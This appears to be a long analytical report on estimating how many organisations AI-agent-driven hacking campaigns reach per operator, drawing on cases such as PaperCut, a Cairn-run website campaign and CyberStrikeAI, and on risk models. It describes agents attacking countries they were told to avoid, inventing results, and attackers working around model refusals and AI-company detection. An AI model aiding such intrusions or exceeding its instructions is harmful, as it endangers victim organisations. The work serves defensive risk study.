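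Each company's logs also cover only the use of its own models. The political hacker used several companies' models to check findings, so Anthropic's logs may contain only part of that campaign. Work done without a model, such as an operator testing a stolen password by hand, is not logged by any AI company. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the agents directed conventional hacking tools that did much of the scanning and password testing, and the tools' results appear in the logs only if someone passed them to the model.

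Stolen API keys (the codes that identify paying customers) make it even harder to count operators. The political hacker ran the campaign for a month entirely on other people's keys and switched between them, so the attacks were spread over several accounts and mixed with the owners' activity in the logs. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic linked the activity in both cases, but an investigator who misses such a link would count one operator as several and report too few targets for each.

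The outcomes of attacks are often uncertain. Logs include an agent's claims to have broken in whether or not they are true, so counting claims alone would give too high a number. Counting only confirmed intrusions may give too low a number, because the company may never learn what happened after the attackers copied their data and left. There is evidence that the 2025 espionage group passed its access to other teams, which may have gone much deeper into the same networks without using Claude. Bans also cut campaigns short. The group had reached roughly 30 targets when Anthropic stopped it, and it might have attacked many more in another month.

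The largest gap is the attackers whom nobody detected. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways the company finds cases: automated detection, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. A campaign against many organisations is easier to find in all four ways, so the published cases probably overrepresent large campaigns. They probably also underrepresent attackers who are good at hiding. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with its own models had little reason to use Claude, where detection was likely, and suggested that the group wanted people to notice. Campaigns that run on downloadable models leave nothing in an AI company's logs and are discovered only through victims, network sensors or the attackers' own mistakes.

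## Campaigns described from attackers' servers and network sensors

Attackers who leave little in any AI company's logs still need servers, and some leave those servers open to anyone who finds the address. An open server can hold the target lists, the agents' notes and the results from every model and conventional tool the attacker used. Sensor networks, a second source, consist of decoy machines that record who attacks them and when. Neither source shows how long the operator spent reading or thinking, and neither includes what the attacker has deleted.

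### Stage counts from the PaperCut campaign

The PaperCut campaign has the most complete counts of targets reaching each stage of any AI-agent campaign so far. PaperCut announced the flaws on 27 August 2026, and four days later an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began working on them in an empty workspace. GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker's server since early July because of attacks on other products. Blackpoint Cyber found an open directory on the same server while investigating a break-in. The attacker entered the first real target, in Australia, just under four hours after starting, and had domain administrator access there about two hours later. The full campaign began the next morning.

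GreyNoise counted how many of the installations reached each stage:

| Stage | Count | Share of installations entered | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered | 440 installations | 100% | |
| Credentials harvested | 280 installations | 64% | 64% |
| System or domain secrets taken | 147 installations | 33% | 53% |
| Domain administrator access | 12 organisations | 3% | 8% |

The last row gives the number of organisations, and the other rows give the number of installations. The difference is small here, because the 425 installations whose owners GreyNoise could identify belonged to 395 organisations. GreyNoise could not identify the owners of another 15. But the units are easy to confuse. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports 204 victim organisations in education, when 204 is the number of installations.

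The count of 12 is also slightly uncertain. GreyNoise's timeline shows the attacker first gaining domain administrator access at the Australian target, but its table of victims by country places all 12 outside Australia. The true total may be 13, or GreyNoise may have treated the Australian target as part of the attacker's testing.

Calculating a success rate also requires the number of installations attacked, which is harder to determine. Blackpoint found a list of 4,107 addresses and a record that the attacker's software took in 517 targets on 1 September. Dividing 440 by 517 gives 85%, but the attacker added more targets the next day, so the real rate was probably lower. Dividing 440 by 4,107 gives 11%, which is probably too low because the attacker's checks removed many addresses before any attack.

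Blackpoint also recovered the attacker's summary of 291 failures. In 60 of them, about a fifth, the attacker ran commands on the installation but failed to create an administrator account. An outside investigator would normally count those 60 installations as entered.

The software could retry failed targets for up to 100 rounds. Repeated attempts on the same target achieved little in the laboratory, but this attacker changed the code between rounds, and one fix completed the work on eight more targets. Because the attacks shared code, they could also fail together. In one batch, a single bug stopped the attack from working at scale until the attacker's side corrected it.

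### Why the first 26 seconds mislead

The campaign looks much slower over a day than over its first 26 seconds:

| Period | Entered | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First 26 seconds after launch | 11 organisations | About 1,500 |
| First hour | 78 organisations | 78 |
| Launch to the last entry on 1 September (14.7 hours) | Just over 223 installations | 15 |
| From then to the last entry on 2 September (16.6 hours) | About 217 installations | 13 |

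At the opening rate, the attacker would have entered all 440 installations in about 17 minutes. It actually took about 31 hours.

A burst like this mostly measures how many tasks started together. The attacker had tested the method and prepared the target lists the day before, so many agents could start at once. Someone with 11 agents and 11 easy targets could produce the same 26-second burst and then have nothing left to attack. The later rates were lower, probably because the easiest installations had already been attacked and the software needed repairs. GreyNoise's timeline lists a performance problem and a bug on the first afternoon.

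The first-hour rate is more useful to a team planning how fast it must respond, because 78 organisations already had an intruder within that hour. The 31-hour average is better for estimating how much damage an operator could do in a month, but it can't simply be multiplied, because that would assume the attacker finds hundreds of new installations with a fresh flaw every day or two.

### What the PaperCut operator left to the agents

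GreyNoise told SC Media that the overwhelming majority of tasks were autonomous, "with a handful of perceived human interruptions". Ten interruptions of ten minutes each, for example, would average about 15 seconds per organisation. The operator may have spent far longer reading results, which leaves no trace unless it leads to an instruction.

Blackpoint concluded that the campaign was "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". It points to the agent's notes from the development work, which mention a user who asked for particular outputs and interrupted a long scan. Ordinary scripts did the scanning, sorting and retrying, handling up to 200 targets at a time. In Blackpoint's view, the AI's main contribution was working out why attacks had failed and changing the code. The two accounts are compatible if a person directed the preparation closely and then mostly let the campaign run.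 It remains unclear how many of the 440 entries needed an agent, since a conventional script might have managed many of them.

Agents probably got domain administrator access at fewer organisations because the operator was absent. They got it at eight of the 78 organisations they entered in the first hour (about 10%), but at only about four of the other 317 (1%). At the first hour's rate, the total would have been about 40. The first targets may have been easier, but GreyNoise also saw delays of several days between entry and domain administrator access, and attributed them only to the attacker not following up. Where the attacker did get that far, it took 5 to 144 minutes. The 12 organisations where agents got this access are therefore a poor estimate of how many the attacker could have taken over with more attention or better automation.

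Unsupervised agents can also attack the wrong targets. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise found 20 victims in eight of them, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. One of the South African victims lost control of its whole network. GreyNoise blames the agents for not following their instructions, but does not know why this happened. Errors in location data could explain some cases, because the attacker used a free database to sort addresses by country. Blackpoint found a later instruction to keep South Africa, Brazil, Nigeria and Zimbabwe off new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 victims, so someone may have noticed the mistake.

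### More than 1,200 websites in three weeks

Unlike the PaperCut attacker, who used the same flaws everywhere, the agents in a campaign that began on 25 September 2026 had to find a way into each website separately. The Reuters story *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026) reports that by mid-October a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents had tried more than 1,200 websites and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including farm equipment maker Deere, appliance company SharkNinja and engine maker Cummins.

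That is a success rate of about 8%. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. In one, the agents found no flaws in a large company's main application, searched for related systems, and got in through one of those after hours of trial and error. Few people would spend that long on one of 1,200 targets, but the agents' whole campaign used only about $5,000 worth of tokens, or roughly $4 per website tried and $50 per success.

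The number of attacks in progress can be estimated by multiplying the attempts started per hour by the hours each one took. The 1,200 attempts over three weeks work out to about 2.4 an hour. If every attempt took 23 hours, about 55 would have been running at any time. If failed attempts ended much sooner, the average number running at once could have been as low as five, counting only the successful attempts. Several agents could work on the same website, so the number of agent instances may have been higher.

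The hacker's instructions described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Forlini (2026) writes in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the hacker had nothing more to do after sending the agents off. That probably understates the preparation. The campaign ran on Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates agents working towards a goal. Snorre Fagerland, who discovered the campaign for the security company NorForge, quotes a typical task in *Inside Cairn* (2026). It describes the targets as confirmed shopping websites in four countries, within a certain range of traffic, where software had already checked that customers could place orders. Fagerland thinks the attacker automated much of the process of feeding in tasks. The $50 per success does not include the time spent building that process.

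The campaign reached about five companies a day, roughly nine times the rate of the single operators in Anthropic's reports, who reached about one organisation every two days. This comparison calls for caution because more than one person may have run the campaign. Satter describes one hacker, but Fagerland describes a cluster of activity spread over 14 control panels and sometimes calls it a group. If three people ran it, each would account for fewer than two companies a day.

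The other reason is how far the attackers got into each victim's systems. SharkNinja said the hackers had reached a standalone site that held only product support information, Cummins was investigating a supplier's website, and Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The extortionist and the political hacker in Anthropic's reports stole data from many of their victims, which is usually more work than breaking into a website.

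The total of 100 companies probably rests largely on the agents' own records. Fagerland reports more than 1,100 "projects" in the campaign, and 林 (2026) points out in the Taiwanese news report *駭客用AI代理入侵網站，Cairn逾20個控制台曝露紀錄* that these are task records. Some tasks ended when the agents confirmed a weakness, while others continued until the agents had access. Fagerland checked one task marked as complete and found the attacker's back door still on the victim's website. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged an incident, but most of the companies Reuters contacted did not reply. On the university network described earlier, two of the 11 findings from the better version of ARTEMIS were false even after an automatic check. A similar error rate here would leave about 80 of the 100 companies.

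The total may still be a better guide to future campaigns than PaperCut's, because the websites had less in common. If the outcomes were unrelated, the formula for the spread gives a standard deviation of about 10, so a repeat of the campaign would usually break into between 80 and 120 companies. But with 1,200 targets, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 35 and widens the likely range to between 30 and 170.

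### An agent that entered nothing

The attacker in Unit 42's case let an agent choose its own targets and methods. Unit 42 recovered the log of a session on 7 May 2026 and found no human input after the initial task. The agent first picked a product with 84 reachable installations. It found a vulnerable version but could not get in, and gave up on that product. It then compared 10 product families and moved to the one with 25,209 installations in China. It again found vulnerable versions but did not get into any of them. Both attacks required settings that the installations it found did not have.

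The same person also ran attacks by hand, which yielded data from three organisations and the ability to run commands on 11 endpoints. The case is weak evidence that agents were still much worse than people at breaking in, because the agent found only three vulnerable installations in its second attempt. An agent that succeeded against half of such targets would still fail at all three one time in eight. The manual attacks also used different flaws, which may have been easier to exploit.

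The attacker had given a coding agent access to the folders used to develop the attacks, and Unit 42 thought it notable that these folders matched the successful campaigns. The chat logs do not survive, so it is unclear how much of the work the agent did and how much was manual. The attacker had deleted a file listing an unknown number of other targets, so the total of more than 460 attempts is incomplete.

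Unit 42 writes that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". That estimate seems too high. The agent checked the versions of roughly 40 installations, which would take a person ten hours at 15 minutes each, and much less with a simple script. Comparing the product families would add some hours. The faster targeting also led to no break-ins, so on this evidence it added nothing to throughput beyond the search stage.

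### Twelve agents and too much output

*BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes a single operator, based in Taiwan, who built a system of 12 agents and aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included banks, universities, military systems and emergency services. Acronis confirmed that the operator breached universities and emergency services providers and stole medical and personal data.

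The agents had different jobs, and some only built or maintained the system, so the count of 12 agents is not the number of targets under attack at once. It is not a measured fan-out either, because the agents produced more data than one person could handle, along with frequent mistakes and invented results. If each of 12 agents produced a report every half hour that took five minutes to read, the operator would face two hours of reading for every hour that passed.

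To solve this, the operator gave the agents a lot of autonomy and told them not to interrupt. This reduced the intervention time but left bad decisions uncorrected. The agents skipped potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, because they decided these were out of scope. Such mistakes are harder to notice than false claims of success, because an operator who follows up a false claim eventually discovers that it is false, but has little reason to look at a target the agents have dropped.

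Part of the trouble came from the models. The operator used commercial models to help build the system, but they repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or attack anything. The operator then switched to downloadable models, which were less effective and ran on local machines with too little computing power. A stronger model that did not refuse would probably have left the operator with fewer errors to deal with, but it might also have produced more output to read, since a more capable agent finds more.

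Acronis presents the case as showing how effectively one person can act with a system of agents. The confirmed breaches support that to some extent, but "hundreds" refers to the organisations targeted. Because the number breached is unknown, the case is better evidence about the operator's workload than about throughput.

### Many agents, few known break-ins

A campaign against Japanese organisations used an even larger set of agents. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises an analysis by TrendAI, Trend Micro's business-security division, of three servers that attackers had left open. On one server, an open-source tool called CyberStrikeAI divided the stages of an attack among 44 agents. In a short period in October 2026, the tool carried out what TrendAI calls "validation activity" against at least 19 organisations,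 at least 16 of them in Japan.

This phrase seems to mean that the agents tested whether weaknesses were real. The count of 19 covers organisations that were probed, and possibly some that were entered, so it cannot be used as a count of break-ins. TrendAI found a report and an index of evidence for each organisation, which the agents had produced in a fixed format. This makes 19 a fairly reliable count of attempts, although the reports could still contain false claims.

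The other two servers TrendAI described show why the number of agents is a bad guide to damage. On one, a person led the attacks and used a language model to help with planning and tools. That campaign lasted 24 days, and the attacker stole land and commercial records, Windows passwords and email from at least one victim. On the other, an experienced attacker used AI only for help writing tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October.

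Attackers had previously used CyberStrikeAI against FortiGate firewalls. In the FortiGate campaign that Amazon's cloud division reported in early 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 devices in about five weeks, more than in any other campaign covered here. Scripts did much of the scanning, so the number of agents running may have had little effect on the total. The attacker took over the central account systems of only "several" organisations. The share could be as low as PaperCut's 3%, but it can't be calculated without knowing how many organisations owned the devices.

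Some reports don't count hosts or organisations. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal campaign that Google observed, in which a multi-agent system collected thousands of credentials. A Google analyst called it a mass exploitation campaign. But one server can hold thousands of credentials, so the speed of collection is compatible with any number of victims from one to thousands.

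### The campaigns side by side

| Campaign | Operators | Agents | Targets attempted | Entered | Deeply compromised | Duration | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut | Unknown | Hundreds | At least 517 | At least 440 installations, at 395 identified organisations | 12 organisations | Two days from empty workspace to last recorded entry | Attacker's server and network sensors |
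| Websites, autumn 2026 | One, or a small group | Unknown | More than 1,200 websites | Websites of more than 100 companies | Unknown | About three weeks | Open control panels |
| Unit 42, agent alone | One | Unknown | Unknown; three vulnerable installations in the main search | None | None | One session | Attacker's open server |
| Unit 42, manual and agent work together | One | Unknown | More than 460 | Three organisations lost data; commands run on 11 endpoints | Unknown | Unknown | Attacker's open server |
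| BOSSAI | One | 12 | Hundreds of organisations | Some universities and emergency services providers; number unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Attacker's infrastructure |
| FortiGate | Probably one, or a small group | Unknown | Unknown | More than 600 firewalls | Several organisations | About five weeks (11 January to 18 February 2026) | Amazon's investigation |
| CyberStrikeAI | Unknown | 44 | At least 19 organisations | Unknown | Unknown | A short period in October 2026 | Attacker's open server |

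No row has all the data needed to calculate throughput per operator. The website campaign comes closest, but the main doubts are whether one person ran it and how many of the recorded break-ins were real. The PaperCut row has the best outcome data but lacks the number of operators. Its agent count is also of limited use, because GreyNoise's timeline records hundreds of remote connections at launch, and one agent can open several.

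The two largest sets of agents in the table also did different kinds of work. The hundreds of agents in the PaperCut campaign mostly repeated a known attack, while CyberStrikeAI's 44 agents each handled part of an attack. Adding agents that repeat an attack can increase the number of organisations attacked at once, but adding agents that share the stages may only split the same work into smaller parts.

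### Which attackers investigators find

All of these campaigns came to light because someone made a mistake or attacked enough targets to attract attention. In Unit 42's case, the agent made the mistake when the attacker asked it to share files. It opened the whole home folder to the internet, including target lists and logs. If agents often do this, open servers will over-represent the attackers who give agents the most freedom, and a survey of those servers would make unsupervised attacks look more common than they are.

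Fagerland found the website campaign by searching for control panels that needed no password. The idea came from a September report by another company, Gambit Security, which had recovered a criminal's server and identified the programs on it. Most such panels require a login, so the search found only the minority left open. More than 20 of the open panels looked malicious, and all of those appeared to be run for money. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity and assumed that state attackers know how to secure their panels. Security testers working with their clients' permission had also left panels open, so an investigator has to separate legal tests from attacks before counting the attacks.

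The published cases are a small part of the total. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that investigators have found about 1,000 such servers since October. Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. There are probably far fewer attackers than servers. If each attacker used 14 servers, as the website campaign did, there would be about 70 attackers, which is still far more than the number of campaigns described in detail.

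Investigators are also more likely to find large operations. If each server has an independent chance q of being left open and discovered, the chance of finding an operator with n servers is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 5%, investigators would find 5% of operators who have one server and 51% of those who have 14. If 90 small operators had one server and 50 targets each, and ten large operators had 14 servers and 1,200 targets each, the average operator would have 165 targets. Investigators would expect to find about 4.5 of the small operators and five of the large ones. The operators they found would average about 660 targets, four times the true average.

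The bias is weaker if carelessness is a habit of the operator rather than a separate accident on each server. Someone who forgets a password on one server may forget it on all 14, while a careful operator secures them all. If every operator left either all servers open or none, and any open server led investigators to its owner, the number of servers would make no difference. Real operators are probably somewhere in between, since the website campaign's 14 open panels suggest a habit more than separate accidents.

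Security companies also choose which cases to publish. They sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to favour large campaigns, and one against 395 organisations attracts more attention than one against four. They do publish smaller cases. Satter mentions two from Gambit, one with breaches at seven organisations and another with breaches at 25 companies and the theft of at least 600,000 credit card records. Unit 42 published a case in which the agent failed completely. But failed agents are newsworthy mainly while such agents are new, so published failures may become rarer even if failures remain common.

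These biases matter more for averages across campaigns than for showing what is possible, because one well-documented case is enough to establish that agents can enter hundreds of organisations in two days. The evidence may also understate how deeply attackers get into networks. An attacker who secures the server, works slowly and stays inside a few networks for months is less likely to appear in it, and may reach domain administrator access at far more than 3% of the organisations entered.

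## Comparison with mass attacks that used no AI

Agents have entered hundreds of organisations in two days, but ordinary programs broke into thousands of machines long before AI agents existed. A long list of victims therefore isn't enough to show that AI made much difference. It has to be compared with the number of organisations the same attacker could have entered with conventional tools.

### Slammer and MOVEit

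On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within 10 minutes. The program was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph.

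The number of hosts infected by Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. At that rate, one infected host would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. In practice, growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks. Infections by an earlier worm, Code Red, took 37 minutes to double but reached more hosts, over 359,000.

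Slammer needed no operator once it was running, and each infected host helped to attack others, so the victims supplied the computing power. Attackers who use AI agents usually have to pay for computing power or steal it. But Slammer's intrusions were shallow, because the worm did nothing on a host except send out more copies of itself. The resulting traffic still disrupted cash machines and airline flights.

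The MOVEit thefts of 2023 were more like the recent agent campaigns. In late May, a criminal group called Cl0p began stealing data from organisations that used MOVEit, a file-transfer program, through a flaw that its maker had not yet fixed. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* counts 2,773 affected organisations and about 95.8 million affected people as of June 2024.

The thieves took data from only "hundreds" of MOVEit installations, though. Many of the 2,773 organisations were affected because a supplier, or a supplier's subcontractor, used the program. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900, each installation accounted for 3 to 14 affected organisations on average. The total kept growing long after the thefts. According to TechTarget, an Emsisoft analyst had tracked only about 270 affected organisations by July 2023. Most of the later increase probably came from organisations disclosing old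 thefts.

Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said that as far as the agency knew, the thieves took only what was stored in the program when they got in. That still exposed the data of tens of millions of people, so a shallow intrusion can do a lot of harm if it reaches files that hold many people's data.

| Attack | AI agents | Entered | Time taken | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | No | At least 75,000 hosts | Mostly within 10 minutes | One flaw |
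| MOVEit, 2023 | No | Hundreds of installations | Unknown; thefts began by 27 May | One flaw |
| PaperCut, 2026 | Yes | At least 440 installations | About 31 hours | The same flaws everywhere |
| Websites, 2026 | Yes | Websites of more than 100 companies | About three weeks | Different for each website |

MOVEit and PaperCut are the closest match because each count covers installations of a single business program. A reader could not tell from the two totals alone which attacker used AI.

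### Herley's two kinds of attack

In both Slammer and MOVEit, the attackers probably did most of the technical work before they had a single victim. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had drawn attention to this kind of attack in 2010 in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* later gave the idea a simple mathematical form. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N users, an attack is scalable when

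C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

which means that attacking twice as many users costs much less than twice as much. Spam and worms are examples. An attack is non-scalable when its cost is proportional to N, as when a criminal researches each person before writing to them. Herley counts any attack that needs effort for each target as non-scalable, and concludes that most types of attack are.

This difference determines who gets attacked. When costs barely rise with the number of targets, "you attack everyone as often as possible", as Herley put it in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A criminal who has to work on each target needs victims who are worth more than average. Herley says so many people with poor security escape harm because most attacks never reach them.

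Finding the worthwhile targets is also hard. In one of Herley's examples, one user in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

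Breaking into accounts may not bring in any money. Thieves can steal bank passwords in bulk, but to keep the money they need "mules", people who pass it on before the bank reverses the transfer. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the number of mules thieves can recruit limits how much they can keep. The break-in stage of an attack can therefore be scalable even when the later stages are not.

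Herley wrote about criminals who attack ordinary internet users for profit. Organisations are fewer than individual users and usually more valuable targets, and spies don't need to make a profit. The distinction between the two kinds of cost still applies in these cases, but the conclusion that most potential victims are safe may not hold.

### How AI could change the costs

AI would matter most if it made attacks that need work on each target nearly as easy to repeat as spam. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will do this. An attacker could find thousands of easy flaws in products with thousands of users each, instead of searching for one obscure flaw in a product with millions. The attacker could also base each ransom on what is on the victim's device. The paper shows that such attacks were practical with the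 models of the time, though some were still too expensive to use widely. Within months, the 2025 extortionist was using an agent to help set ransoms.

A simple formula shows why the work on each target matters so much. Suppose a campaign takes F hours of the operator's time to prepare and c hours for each target. With H hours available, the operator can attack

N = (H − F) / c

targets. With 100 hours, 40 of them for preparation, and five hours per target, the operator can attack 12. If AI cuts the preparation to four hours, the number rises to 19. If AI instead cuts the work per target to half an hour, it rises to 120. For a worm, c is already close to zero, so AI can help mainly with the preparation.

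Computing costs can grow with the number of targets even when the operator's hours do not. In the autumn 2026 website campaign that Satter reported, attacking twice as many websites would presumably have cost about twice as much in tokens, so the attack was non-scalable by Herley's definition. But each success cost only about $50. If a person charged $50 an hour and needed the same 23 hours as the agents for a typical break-in, the labour would cost $1,150, even without counting failures. A victim worth $200 to the attacker would then be profitable to attack with agents but not by hand.

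Choosing targets well also matters less when each attempt costs less. In Herley's example, if each attack cost a hundredth as much, the attacker would need only one success in 2,000, so the visible sign would have to be five times as common among worthwhile targets instead of 500 times.

A critic of Anthropic's 2025 espionage report, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, said that AI probably lowers labour costs but doesn't rewrite the rules. That may be right, but if labour costs are what protect most potential victims, a large enough fall would expose many of them even if nothing else changed.

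### Two readings of the PaperCut campaign

A sceptic can attribute most of the 440 PaperCut break-ins to a conventional tool rather than to AI, because the tool tried the same flaws on many installations at once. It might still have broken into most of the same installations if the attacker had shut down every agent once the code was working.

The argument that AI helped depends on the work before and after those entries. GreyNoise's timeline shows that the attacker had a first multi-threaded tool about 85 minutes after creating an empty workspace. Within seconds, the tool had identified 462 installations that might be vulnerable.

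Faster preparation adds only modestly to the number of victims in a single campaign. Suppose the work would have taken 40 hours without AI and took four with it. If owners fix half of the vulnerable installations each week, starting 36 hours earlier gives the attacker about 16% more targets. The operator gains more from being able to prepare more campaigns. Cl0p attacked four file-transfer programs, including MOVEit, between 2020 and 2023. An operator who could prepare an attack in an afternoon might manage far more than that, if enough new flaws became public. The comparison slightly favors the PaperCut attacker, who could study a published fix, while Cl0p had none to study for MOVEit.

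The work after entry is closer to what Carlini and colleagues had in mind, because the victims' networks differed. Blackpoint Cyber broke down the 60 cases where the attacker could run commands but not create an administrator account: 19 installations refused permission, at least 17 could not reach the Windows network they were supposed to belong to, seven were not running Windows, and the rest failed for less common reasons. The attacker's records grouped these failures by cause so that the next version of the code could deal with each one, whereas a simple script would have repeated the same command on all 60.

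However, much of this work applied to a type of network rather than to one organisation. Once the code could handle one configuration, it needed almost no extra work to handle every other installation with that configuration. Programmers without AI have always improved their tools in this way, and a skilled one could probably have made the same repairs more slowly. AI seems to have reduced the time each repair took, and perhaps the skill it needed.

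The sceptic is probably right about the number of entries, and Blackpoint makes a good case that AI saved the operator a lot of work. The campaign is weaker evidence on whether agents can get deep into many different networks with little effort, because the attacker did not follow up every entry. Where the agents did gain domain administrator access, GreyNoise saw them use three different routes.

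### Evidence from more varied targets

The website campaign is better evidence that AI can reduce the work on each target, because a program built around one flaw could not have found a separate way into each website. But conventional scanners can test a website for thousands of known weaknesses, and nobody has published how many of the same 1,200 websites such a scanner would have got into. If it had got into 60, the agents would have added about 40 companies rather than 100.

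How much AI adds also depends on who is using it. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the research company OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and the agent researched the victim's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote the code to exploit them. AI accounts for all 14 breaches if this attacker could not have carried out any of them alone, but it would account for only four if an expert who could have breached ten companies by hand had reached the same total.

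Experts may also get more out of the same model. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied records left by attackers' AI tools. It found that novices could build malicious tools but had limited success with them, while skilled attackers built highly effective ones. A test with only novices or only experts would therefore give a poor estimate for everyone else.

Talos also describes two operations with similar success rates. In one, an attacker used AI to build a system for stealing passwords and source code. A fast scanner picked out likely targets, and a slower program then worked through each of them. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and Talos found stolen material from 54 of them, or 0.6%. In the other, an attacker tried weak passwords on more than 8,800 installations of a file-sharing program and got into 68, or 0.8%. Talos found no direct evidence that AI had helped to make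 the tools for that operation. A reader couldn't tell from the rates alone which attacker relied on AI, and the targets and methods were too different for the two rates to measure its effect.

eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* quotes Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, who thought an AI coding agent had made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster". If that applied to the whole attack, they would have breached about five companies instead of seven in the same time without it. That gain is far too small to make targeted attacks take as little effort per target as spam. But Sela was giving an impression, not a measurement, and the hackers were closely involved, rewriting their instructions when the agent's commands failed. Agents that work unattended could save much more of the operator's time.

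### Isolating the contribution of AI

Unit 42's case is the closest to a comparison of attacks with and without AI. An unsupervised agent broke into nothing, while the same person's manual attacks succeeded. In the manual attacks, the person returned to one government body in Malaysia over several days and adapted the attack to it. Here the person did the work specific to a target, and the agent did the searching, which conventional software already does well. But the comparison is not fair, because the agent and the person used different flaws.

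A fairer comparison would give the same operator similar targets and the same number of hours, once with agents and once with only conventional tools. Those tools should include modern scanners and ready-made attack software, since a comparison with someone typing every command would exaggerate what AI adds. The targets in each trial also need to differ in their flaws, because a script may break into all of them if they share one, leaving agents little room to do better.

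To learn which successes depended on adapting to a particular target, an investigator could also rerun the agents' finished scripts on fresh copies of the targets, with no model involved. If the agents had entered 100 installations and the scripts alone entered 90, only about ten would have needed a model's decisions during the attack. The AI's script-writing might still have contributed to the other 90, but that reduces preparation work, and the reduction does not grow with each new target.

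Depth should be measured per hour of the operator's time, because breadth alone can hide most of the effect. An invented example shows how. One operator attacks 200 organisations twice, on fresh copies each time:

| | Conventional tools | Agents and conventional tools |
|---|---|---|
| Entered, of 100 organisations with the same flaw | 60 | 62 |
| Entered, of 100 organisations with different flaws | 5 | 25 |
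| Domain administrator access, of all 200 | 2 | 10 |
| Operator hours | 40 | 40 |

With agents, the operator enters 87 organisations instead of 65, an increase of about a third. Over the same 40 hours, the operator enters five times as many of the varied targets and gains domain administrator access at five times as many organisations. If the comparison had included only the organisations with the same flaw and counted only entry, the agents would have added two victims.

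## Risk models and safety thresholds that need a measure of scale

A risk model estimates how much harm attackers could do with an AI model. A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a company must add safeguards. The number of targets one operator can attack matters to both, but risk modellers have mostly had to guess it, and the best-known company thresholds don't specify a number.

### Where throughput enters a risk estimate

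Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as the product of how often someone starts an attack, the chance that the whole attack succeeds and the harm if it does. For cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the first term in two:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

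Attempts per actor per year is a throughput, counted at the stage where the attacker tries to break in. Organisations entered per year can't replace it, because that number already excludes failed attempts, and multiplying it by the full chance of success would count those failures twice.

One of the study's scenarios shows how rough the estimate of attempts is. In it, a group of about ten criminals breaks into small companies through flaws in public-facing web applications, then steals and encrypts their data for ransom. An attempt begins when the group tries to exploit a flaw at a company it has chosen, so scanning the internet for targets doesn't count.

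Murray and colleagues assumed that half of attempts fail after one day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and perhaps succeed. That averages 4.25 person-days per attempt, which they rounded up to five. With six of the ten people working on attacks, the group could make six attempts a week. They halved this to three a week, or about 150 a year, because ten people would struggle to organise so many. Two other methods gave 350 and 400 a year. Murray and colleagues settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

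The figure of 350 came from dividing the number of successful attacks by an assumed 10% chance of success. The study later puts that chance at 6.4%, which would raise the figure to about 550, above the top of the range.

The five person-days correspond to intervention time in the supervision formulas. If agents cut them to half a day, the same arithmetic would give about 1,500 attempts a year instead of 150. Measuring operator time per target could therefore change the risk estimate tenfold, even if the agents were no better at breaking in.

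### Volume uplift across nine scenarios

The study calls the growth in the number of attacks volume uplift:

volume uplift = (attempts per actor × actors, with AI) / (attempts per actor × actors, without AI)

Murray and colleagues estimated attack volume for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They compared a world without useful AI to one with the best AI of October 2025 and one with AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. Volume generally rose with AI, most of all for amateur phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords, but it fell for espionage in the scenario with 2025 AI.

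The most likely values for the ransomware scenario give a rough idea of the size of the effect:

| | Groups | Attempts per group per year | Volume compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 10 | 200 | 1 |
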